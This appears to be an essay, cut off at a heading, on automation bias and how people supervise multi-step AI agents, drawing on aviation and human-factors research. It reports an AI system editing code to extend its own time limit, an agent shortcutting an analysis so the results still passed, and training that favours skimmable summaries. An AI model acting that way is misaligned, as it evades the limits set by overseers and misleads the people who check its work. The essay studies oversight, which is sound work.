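# Automation bias when people supervise AI agents that act in many steps

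## From judging advice to supervising actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice or actions instead of checking for oneself. Aviation psychologists documented it in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over work such as plotting fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. Researchers have since found it well outside aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites evidence that radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them wrong recommendations.

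Most of that research concerned systems that give advice, for instance by sounding an alarm or suggesting a diagnosis. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a bank login. Someone still has to notice and correct its errors, and that supervisor is often the user, who turned to the agent to save time. What psychologists learned about people who receive advice may not apply to people who supervise actions.

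### The errors and their names

In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the bias through two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter and the flight plan disagree. A commission error is following the system when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both errors to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means that people rely on an alarm, or the absence of one, instead of checking for themselves.

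The definition includes "other available evidence," so a pilot displays automation bias by obeying a bad navigation instruction while the instruments show a discrepancy. If nothing contradicted the instruction, obeying it would be a more ordinary mistake.

Complacency, which writers often conflate with automation bias, means checking an automated system less often than its actual error rate warrants. A complacent person can still avoid errors if the system happens to be right whenever they fail to check. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how close they are to complacency. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, the person has seen contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Putting better evidence on the screen might therefore help people who never looked, but should do much less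 for people who looked and deferred.

People can also trust automation too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, some reject its advice even where it outperforms human judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Automation bias is therefore common but not universal.

### Two experiments from the cockpit

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested pilots in a flight simulator. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount it, an engine caught fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, while only 25% of those using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same figures but applies the 75% to crews rather than pilots, so it is safer to read them as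 a large difference in a simulator than as error rates to expect in flight. Because some pilots shut down the wrong engine even without automated advice, only the gap between the groups can count against the automated checklist.

A later simulator trial suggests that knowing the right procedure gives little protection against automation bias. Pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and on the way the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Beforehand, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today, the same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

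Neither result shows whether automation makes people less watchful or whether people simply miss a lot in a busy cockpit. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment designed to answer that question in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple desktop simulation. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. At the same time, they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events across eight trials of a little over eight minutes each.

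Half the students had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended the response. The other half had only the instruments. The experimenters warned the aided group that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and that the instruments were always right. They set the aid to miss six events and to give directions that contradicted the instruments on six others.

On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the very same events, or 3%. On the six events with wrong directions, the aided students followed the aid 3.92 times, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. (No comparison with the other group is possible here, because nobody can obey an aid they don't have.)

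The aided group nevertheless did better overall. It responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the unaided group, because it gained more on the 88 events that the aid handled properly than it lost on the other 12. The total score therefore obscures the aided group's worse performance when the aid failed, and those failures are what supervision is meant to catch.

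Blind faith doesn't explain the result very well either, because the students trusted the aid less than it deserved and still failed to check. On average they guessed it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the directions it gave. Skitka did find that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, though that is a correlation from a questionnaire given after the session. In her further experiment with 144 students, explicit training about the two errors cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. This is some reason to treat the two errors separately. A person warned about bad directions can check each direction when it arrives, but when the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the person to check.

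The participants were students who worked at a desktop computer for about an hour with nothing at stake. The experiment is good evidence that an aid can reduce checking, but it doesn't show how much less a professional would check over months of use.

### Who carries out the last stage

In all of these experiments, a person carried out the final action, which is only one of the stages that can be automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. For example, a thermometer automates only some information gathering, while a thermostat automates all four stages for one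 narrow purpose.

The aid in the 1999 experiment automated the first three stages: it monitored the gauges, detected when one had gone into the red and selected a response. The student carried out the response, so the aid's output was a recommendation, meaning a single output that has no effect until a person acts on it. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, note that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. The bias may well be stronger still when the system acts by itself, but experiments with recommendations cannot show whether it is.

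They do show that the final stage is a weak safeguard when people perform it without thinking. The students had to press a button to make a commission error, and they pressed it about two-thirds of the time. Still, having to act gives people a moment to look, and often puts the evidence in front of them.

An agent takes over all four stages and repeats them. It reads a web page, interprets it, selects a next step and takes it. The result of that step is new information, and the cycle starts again. This produces a chain of actions, in which later steps build on earlier ones.

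### Plans, traces and approval prompts

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how this works in current systems, drawing partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A large language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into a plan. Software around the model then executes the plan using files, accounts and other programs. Users therefore hand over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to do the task, often in ways they never specified. Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan and again when the system turns the plan into actions. The paper calls the resulting distance the "goal-plan-execution gap".

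The supervisor sees the agent's work through the trace, a record of its plan, steps, stated reasons and screenshots. Traces can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a case in which researchers gave a system of five cooperating agents a trivia question about which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and the log was 7,230 words long. Looking up the answer would probably have taken a user less time than reading the log.

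Many agents also show approval prompts, which ask a person to allow a particular action before it runs. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the system would ask permission before consequential actions and that the user could interrupt at any time. An approval prompt gives the person back a small part of the last of the four stages. The agent has still gathered the information, analysed it and selected the action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a sound approval requires the user to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the plan and of what the agent has already done. This is a position paper based on earlier research, with no new measurements of how users cope. But these requirements are hard to dispute, and a prompt with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons meets few of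 them.

### One subscription, or twenty steps

To illustrate the difference, suppose a man finds two monthly charges from the same online storage company on his card statement. They look like duplicates, but they pay for two separate accounts, one of which holds his partner's photographs.

Suppose first that he asks an assistant for advice. It reads the statement and recommends cancelling one of the charges as a duplicate. To object, he only needs to know that the charges belong to different accounts, and he can take a week to find out. If he goes to cancel without checking, he will probably have to open the account, where he may see the photographs. If he forgets about it, he keeps paying as before.

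Now suppose he gives an agent access to his bank, mailbox and budget and asks it to cancel duplicate subscriptions. The agent takes twenty steps. In steps 1 to 5 it collects recurring charges from statements and emails. In steps 6 to 8 it compares them and marks three pairs as duplicates, making the mistake about the storage accounts at step 7. In steps 9 to 14 it cancels one subscription from each pair. In steps 15 to 17 it writes to the three vendors for refunds, in steps 18 and 19 it lowers the figures in the household budget, and at step 20 it reports that it has finished.

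He still needs to know that the charges belong to different accounts. To object effectively, he must now also know:

- that the agent made a judgement about those charges at step 7, and that it went by the company's name;
- which steps have already run, and whether the cancellation is one of them;
- which later steps relied on the match (here the letter to the storage company, the new budget and the final report);
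- what he can still undo, and how long the company keeps files after an account closes.

Doing nothing also has a different consequence. If he ignores a recommendation to cancel, he keeps paying for a subscription he may not need, but if he ignores the agent, the cancellation goes through. The two errors also become harder to tell apart. Clicking "Allow" on the cancellation while an email in plain view shows two separate accounts would be a commission error. If the agent never asks, he hasn't followed any advice. He has failed to notice a problem that nobody flagged, which is an omission error even though the agent was doing something wrong rather than staying silent. It would be rash to assume that the 41% or the 65% from the students' gauges applies to a case like this.

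### Before, during and after the run

A person can supervise an agent before, during, or after a run. Passi and Singh call these steering, real-time monitoring, and post-hoc auditing.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance. The man could forbid all cancellations without his approval, or mention at the outset that the household has two storage accounts. Steering takes little effort and happens before any damage, but he has to foresee the mistake, and someone who remembered the two accounts might not have needed the warning. Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that it will hold. Passi and Singh recall tests of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

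Monitoring means following the trace as it grows, answering approval prompts and stopping the agent when something looks wrong. It is the only one of the three that can catch an unforeseen error before the harm is done. It is hard because the supervisor has to pick out what matters from a dense record while the agent keeps working, and people tend to pay less attention when a system seems to be doing well. The timing of a review also matters. An approval prompt for the storage cancellation at step 11 would come four steps after the mistaken match and might not show how the agent arrived at it. A checkpoint, a planned stop for a person to review the work before the agent continues, could come straight after step 8. The man would then see three pairs of charges on one screen while every subscription was still running.

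According to Passi and Singh, auditing is the moment that research and product design favour most. The simplest audit checks only the final output, which would have missed the agent's error in one case from their fieldwork. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

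The household agent's report could pass in much the same way. It lists three cancelled duplicates and a lower monthly total, the budget matches it, and three confirmation emails are in the inbox. All of this is accurate except that the second storage account was not a duplicate. To find the mistake, the man would have to go back to step 7 and ask what that account was for, and by then the company may have deleted the photographs.

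## How attention falls away while the system works

Someone using a household agent for the first time will probably watch it closely. Once it has handled ten jobs well, watching the eleventh seems like a waste of time, so he cooks dinner while it runs and has only a vague idea of what it is doing. When it makes a mistake, he notices late, or he notices in time but can't tell what to do about it.

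Human-factors researchers have studied every step in this sequence, mostly in aircraft, control rooms and cars. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and very little of it comes from studies of people supervising AI agents.

### Complacency as divided attention

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once, and the tasks they do by hand compete with the automated task for their attention. People take attention away from whatever seems to be working without them. Each time nothing goes wrong, that choice seems right, and they look a little less. A complacent supervisor may therefore be working hard on other tasks, even though the word "complacency" suggests laziness.

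Parasuraman and two colleagues demonstrated this in 1993. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When they only had to watch the engines, they caught nearly all of them, so the faults were easy to see if they looked.

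Skitka's experiment with the joystick and the gauges fits this account. The students without a computer aid also had to steer, yet they hardly ever missed the events that the aid failed to announce to the others. Students neglected the gauges only when they had both a second task and an aid they could rely on to watch the gauges for them.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

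Even a person with nothing else to do will struggle to keep watching for failures if they are rare enough. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants whose operators increasingly watched machines do work they had once done themselves. Drawing on vigilance experiments from 1950, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm should watch for unlikely faults. But operators will stop checking the alarm for the same reason, so they may not notice when it stops working. One classic way to force operators to pay attention was to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

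In vigilance experiments, people typically catch a smaller share of signals as time passes, but they still catch some, so Bainbridge's description of the task as "humanly impossible" is too strong. Not everyone using an automated system looks away, either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on partly automated cars. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more often when the system was on, but this result is not consistent across the literature. Drivers have an obvious reason to keep watching the road, because a crash could injure them.

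The user of an agent has much less reason to look, because he handed over the task so that he could do something else. Mistakes may also be too rare to teach him anything. If his household agent runs once a week and gets one job in fifty wrong, he would have to watch for about a year, on average, to see a mistake, and each week without one would give him another reason to stop watching. Whether he is complacent depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how often one happens. Skipping the check is reasonable if he could lose only the price of a subscription, but much less so if the agent could delete his partner's photographs.

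### Losing track of the work

A supervisor who looks less often eventually loses situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had already made predictions and decisions they would need later. An operator who has only been monitoring has to take over without that preparation, usually when something unusual has gone wrong.

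Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Slides from SA Technologies, engineer Mica Endsley's company, divide it into two difficulties: detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state things are in. An alarm helps people detect the failure but does little to help them understand the situation.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem and recommends an answer. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, from making every decision by hand to leaving every decision to the program. When the program failed, participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had been out of the loop took longer, and slower decisions were associated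 with lower situation awareness, which declined less among participants who had kept more control.

The participants could still report the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people had followed decisions instead of making them. If that is right, telling supervisors to keep their eyes on the screen will solve only part of the problem. A supervisor could watch all twenty steps of the subscription job and correctly report that the agent had matched three pairs of charges, without asking what the second storage account was for.

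The experiment used only one decision task, and a slow decision isn't necessarily a bad one. Awareness and speed were correlated, but that doesn't establish that poor awareness caused the delay. Still, the correlation is in the direction we would expect from Bainbridge's account, and the experiment also shows that attention and understanding do not always go together.

Automation can also hide evidence a supervisor needs. In an industrial plant, an automatic controller may counteract a developing fault so well that the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent can hide problems in a similar way by working around obstacles. If a vendor's website rejects a cancellation because the account still contains files, an agent might send the request to customer service instead. The run would then seem to have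 gone smoothly, and the user would miss the best warning that the account still contained files.

It is also hard for a person to check a machine that the owner installed because it does the job better. A computer can apply more criteria, more quickly, than anyone can verify in real time. The operator can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge asked how someone could do even that if human judgement was inadequate for the job. This problem applies only partly to agents. The household agent may read bank statements much faster than its user, but he has information about the household that the agent lacks, so his judgement of what is acceptable is useful. He can apply that judgement only if he knows which decisions the agent made.

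### Where the losses grow

These findings suggest that people should keep some of the work, which raises the question of which part. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to find out. They compared systems by their degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes over a later stage of a task, or does more of the work within a stage. (The stages are the four introduced earlier, from gathering information to carrying out a decision.)

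More automation improved routine performance and, to a lesser extent, reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The losses seemed to grow unevenly and were most likely once a system went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

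That boundary makes sense given what Endsley and Kiris found. If an agent lists every recurring charge and sorts them by company, the user still has to decide which ones to cancel, which is hard to do without thinking about what each one is for. If the agent instead proposes three cancellations, he can approve them without forming a view of his own. Both approaches save him from searching through statements, but only the second also removes his reason to think about the charges.

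In an earlier experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999, *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*) tested many ways of dividing a dynamic control task between a person and a computer. Having the computer carry out decisions helped most in normal conditions, but people who had been removed from that stage recovered worse from a failure. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness and lower workload. This seems inconsistent with a simple rule that awareness collapses as soon as a machine selects the action. Perhaps people who didn't have to choose had more attention left for the display.

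The two results conflict on which stage matters most, and a designer who wanted to automate only one stage would need to know which result is right. The conflict matters less for a fully autonomous agent, because the agent both selects and carries out the actions.

### The dispute over realistic work

Some researchers treat the trade-off as established. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems designed around their workers, cites Onnasch and colleagues for "clear trade-offs" between routine performance and recovery from failure. Others doubt that the pattern holds outside simple tasks. David Kaber, who worked on the 1999 experiment, later questioned whether the scheme of levels was very useful to designers and pointed to inconsistent results across experiments. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects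 and elaborating it in others could address some of these concerns.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning then tested the model with professional operators in a realistic control-room simulation. They varied the degree of automation and did not find the trade-off that the model predicts and the pooled experiments suggest. The general objection is that a large industrial plant may differ in kind from a laboratory task, because its many parts interact in ways that nobody can predict from simpler settings. If so, averaging more laboratory experiments won't help anyone predict how a control room will behave.

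Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance and had assessed situation awareness inappropriately. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings did point towards the trade-off.

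Several of these criticisms are serious. Without a measure of routine performance, an experiment cannot show whether there was a benefit to trade off. A small study that finds no effect is also weak evidence that no effect exists. But the reply explains why one experiment might have missed the effect, and does not provide a realistic control-room study that found it. The pooled results are the better guide for fairly contained tasks, though the size of the effect in complex professional work remains uncertain.

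Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about control rooms, their result gives little reason to expect that ordinary users of agents will keep track as well as professional operators do. The operators have training, written procedures and colleagues in the room, any of which might protect them from losing track, whereas someone who gives an agent their personal bank statements has none of these.

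### Watching an agent use a screen

Agents differ from the systems in these experiments in ways that could make supervision harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. One reason is speed. Bainbridge argued that if a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is technically inefficient. Agents generally run as fast as they can, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that they generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

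More direct evidence comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The study tested how agents that click and type on ordinary screens respond to dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices against their own interest, such as a pre-ticked box for an extra charge. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and sometimes recognised it but carried on with the task. Human oversight helped them avoid more of the dark patterns.

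This benefit is evidence that a human supervisor can be useful. However, overseeing the agent also added to people's mental load and produced attentional tunnelling, in which someone concentrates on one part of a scene and misses the rest. A supervisor who follows an agent's clicks around a page could easily overlook a ticked box that the agent never touches.

So attention can fail even in a person who is watching carefully. Unlike the complacent supervisor, who looks away from the agent, the tunnelled supervisor looks at too little besides the agent. In the subscription example, the tunnelled supervisor is scarcely better off, because the email that shows two separate accounts may be in a folder the agent never opened. The experiment studied people who were overseeing the agent, which is the favourable case, and it doesn't show how many of them would still be watching after a month of uneventful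 runs.

### Losing the skill to check

Attention can lapse within minutes and recover after a break, while skill fades more slowly and is harder to restore. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects until the output swings back and forth around the target. Without practice, the experienced operator gradually comes to perform like the inexperienced one. When he takes over in an emergency, he needs more skill than in normal conditions but has less than he used to, and he must also work out whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

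Knowledge also fades without use. People recall what they use often more easily, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people, and she called this perhaps the final irony.

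Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The claim rests on several kinds of evidence and an inference that goes beyond that evidence.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of these procedures before the system was introduced and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might account for some of the drop. When doctors did use the system, it gave advice while they continued to perform the task. People who hand over a whole task might lose more skill, but the study did not test this.

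Other evidence bears less directly on the claim. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, as measured by electrodes on the scalp. But brain activity during writing doesn't measure whether someone can spot a mistake later. They also cite research in which experienced software developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This tells us how people supervise now, but the shortcuts may come from lack of time as easily as from lost ability. Finally, some users say that supervising has become tedious or that they no longer think as hard. Their accounts are worth taking seriously as reports of boredom, but people are poor judges of their own skill.

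None of this evidence comes from testing the same people before and after months of supervising agents, so the claim that supervising agents weakens people's ability to do it is an inference. It is plausible because the older research describes how this could happen and the colonoscopy study found a decline in a related case.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and may judge agents partly by whether users approve of the agents' actions. A tired supervisor approves quickly if the explanation reads well. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next review shallower, which leads to even less careful approvals. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and do not measure it from beginning to end. How far it operates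 depends on what developers reward. A developer would break it by checking approvals against an independent record of whether the work was correct.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt to agents quickly enough, because agents keep changing. They are replying to the objection that today's difficulties may be temporary, since people learned roughly how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They also argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions across a plan that the user has to keep in mind while it runs.

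The second reply is weaker, because a more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes, leaving people less to adapt to. The first reply can be extended. People learned to judge search results because a bad result is usually obvious within seconds. Someone whose agent has closed the wrong storage account may not find out until he looks for a photograph, and by then he may not connect the loss with a job the agent reported as finished months earlier.

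## Why people feel less involved in a chain of actions

When the man with two storage accounts finds that the photographs are gone, he may well tell his partner that the agent deleted them. He set the task, gave the agent access and could have stopped it, yet closing the account doesn't feel like his own action. That feeling could also matter before any damage is done, because people have less reason to check an action that doesn't seem to be theirs.

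"Feeling less involved" can mean several things, which researchers study separately. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its result. Psychologists measure it by asking people how much they caused something, or indirectly through their perception of time. Psychological distance is how remote an event seems in time, place, social relation or likelihood. Experimenters usually set the distance and measure how abstractly people think about the event. Felt responsibility is the sense of having to answer for what happens. Researchers ask people to rate it, or infer it from what people are willing to do. A manager can feel responsible for a letter her assistant wrote without feeling that she wrote it, so evidence about one of these feelings doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

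### When an act feels like one's own

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that they caused an act, much as they infer the causes of other events. He thought they do this when they think of the act just before it happens (priority), the thought matches what happens (consistency), and they see no other cause (exclusivity).

People can mistakenly infer that they have some control over another person's movements. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Wegner and two colleagues had participants wear a smock and keep their arms at their sides while an experimenter stood behind them and reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions that described each movement in advance.

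If Wegner was right, an agent weakens all three conditions. The man thought about duplicate subscriptions when he set the task, but the cancellations came some time later. He never thought about closing the storage account, and the agent is an obvious alternative cause. An approval prompt partly restores the first two conditions because it describes the action just before the agent takes it. But the borrowed-arms experiment suggests that a preview can make people feel in control of movements somebody else is making. The man might therefore feel more in control after clicking "Allow" without knowing any more about the account.

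Ratings of control also depend on what people think they ought to answer, so psychologists looked for a measure that doesn't mention control. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that when people act voluntarily and cause a clear effect, such as a tone after a keypress, they perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they really are. Haggard called this shortening intentional binding. When the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer than it is. In the simplest version of the measure, interval estimation, participants estimate how many milliseconds passed between the action and its effect. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

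### An autopilot with four settings

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used interval estimates to find out whether automation weakens the sense of agency by degrees. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft blocked the path, the system detected the conflict. What happened next depended on the setting:

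- the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it;
- the system chose the heading, and the participant entered it and pressed the button;
- the system chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button;
- the system did everything while the participant watched.

Participants then learned from a message whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. The message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did this nine times in each setting, then rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

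Each step up in automation lengthened the estimates and lowered the ratings. Both effects were large. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Participants' longer estimates tended to go with lower ratings (average correlation −0.84). At the shortest delay, however, automation did not significantly change the estimates.

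The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because each person contributed only four pairs of numbers, one for each setting, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four points. People in the fully automatic setting also had no button to press, so they timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of from their own action. That problem doesn't affect the other three settings, where everyone pressed the same button.

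The setting in which people only pressed the button resembles an approval prompt. Although the manoeuvre could not begin until they pressed it, they felt less like its cause than when they had chosen the heading, but more than when they only watched. So clicking "Allow" may give a user some sense of having acted, but probably much less than deciding what to do would.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people struggle to take over from a system that has failed. The study didn't test whether people with a weaker sense of agency catch fewer errors. The proposal is plausible, but hard to separate from a simpler explanation. A person who chose the heading also knows why it was a good one, and that knowledge could explain a better recovery even if the sense of agency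 had no effect.

### Does binding measure agency?

Critics argue that intentional binding reflects the belief that one event caused another, whoever did the causing. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research supporting this view, including work by Marc Buehner, and notes that attention and predictability may also contribute. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, children and adults judged delays as shorter when the experimenter caused the effect than when the two events were unrelated, and as shorter still when they caused the effect themselves. These results suggest that binding depends mainly on causation, and that causing the effect oneself strengthens it.

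Other findings are less favourable to the measure. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites studies that found comparable binding with and without an intended action. In a virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, participants showed no intentional binding at any of three delays. At the two longer delays, they compressed time more after passive movements than after active ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer.

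This leaves the interval estimates from the flight task open to other explanations. Someone who has just worked out a heading may pay less attention to the wait that follows than someone who has been idle. The ratings avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's perception of time. But the low ratings were also accurate, since the people who said they had caused less of the result had done less of the work. The experiment therefore shows people noticing how little they had contributed, which is not a bias. It becomes a danger if they go on to treat the result as not their responsibility.

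### Telling a computer what to do

People who use an agent usually give it an instruction and leave it to act. Didion and colleagues studied a very simple version of this. In their first experiment, which analyzed data from 35 people, participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. The computer then spoke a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants showed binding between their keypress and the beep, but they overestimated the time between the computer's command and the movement.

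The second experiment removed the beep and gave the movement a purpose. After exclusions, 47 people tried to collect points with a ghost that moved left or right. They either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In both cases the computer announced the direction before the ghost moved. Participants judged the gap between their keypress and the announcement to be about 42 milliseconds too short, after adjustment for its length, which indicates binding. They made no significant error in judging the gap between the announcement and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to either result.

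When asked directly, people who had picked the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for their instructions can't rely on an instinctive feeling and should encourage them to stop and reflect.

The timing results are not strong enough to support this conclusion. The first gap began with the participant's own action and the second with the computer's voice, so nobody estimated the time from their instruction to its final result. Participants also never moved the ghost without the computer, so the experiment couldn't show whether giving an instruction feels different from acting directly. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* does describe an older experiment in which commanders had a weaker sense of agency when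 they ordered another person to act than when they acted themselves.

The ratings are more useful for understanding agents. An instruction like "Cancel my duplicate subscriptions" falls between the arrow key and the space bar. The man chose the goal, and the agent's choices are far from random, but he didn't choose which accounts to close. If the ghost experiment applies here, he would see himself as the cause of the cancellations he had named, but he might not see himself as the cause of those the agent chose, which most need his attention.

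*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) includes similar accounts from people who use AI for ordinary tasks. A technology executive felt little ownership of a refund that an AI agent had negotiated with Amazon, but a lot of ownership of graphic novels that AI had helped adapt from the executive's own books. A digital artist who had stayed as uninvolved as possible in making a game said, "I would not call the results mine." One student felt more ownership of a debugging job because the AI had been as confused as the student was. This suggests that agents designed to run smoothly may leave people feeling less ownership, although these are anecdotes, and another respondent felt the same ownership of both of their tasks.

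Two other studies from 2026 come closer to measuring the effect. *The New Social Image* (2026) varied how competent and how proactive a workplace AI was. People reported more accountability when the AI took less initiative, but only if it was competent. Developers of agents are aiming for both competence and initiative. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of personal goals that a language model had written for them, and those who felt more ownership were more likely to act on their goals later. A feeling of ownership can evidently affect what people do, though acting on a goal is different from checking someone else's work.

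None of these studies followed people through months of delegating to an agent. *Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) proposes a four-week experiment that varies whether the user or the AI starts each interaction and how much the user can direct it. The experiment uses a writing assistant for a business task, so its results will apply only partly to agents that send letters and close accounts.

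A weaker sense of agency does not always need fixing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely they wanted to stay involved and who should make the consequential decisions. The man may not want to feel that he made the three refund requests himself. He only needs to stay involved in deciding which accounts are duplicates.

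### How far away the consequences seem

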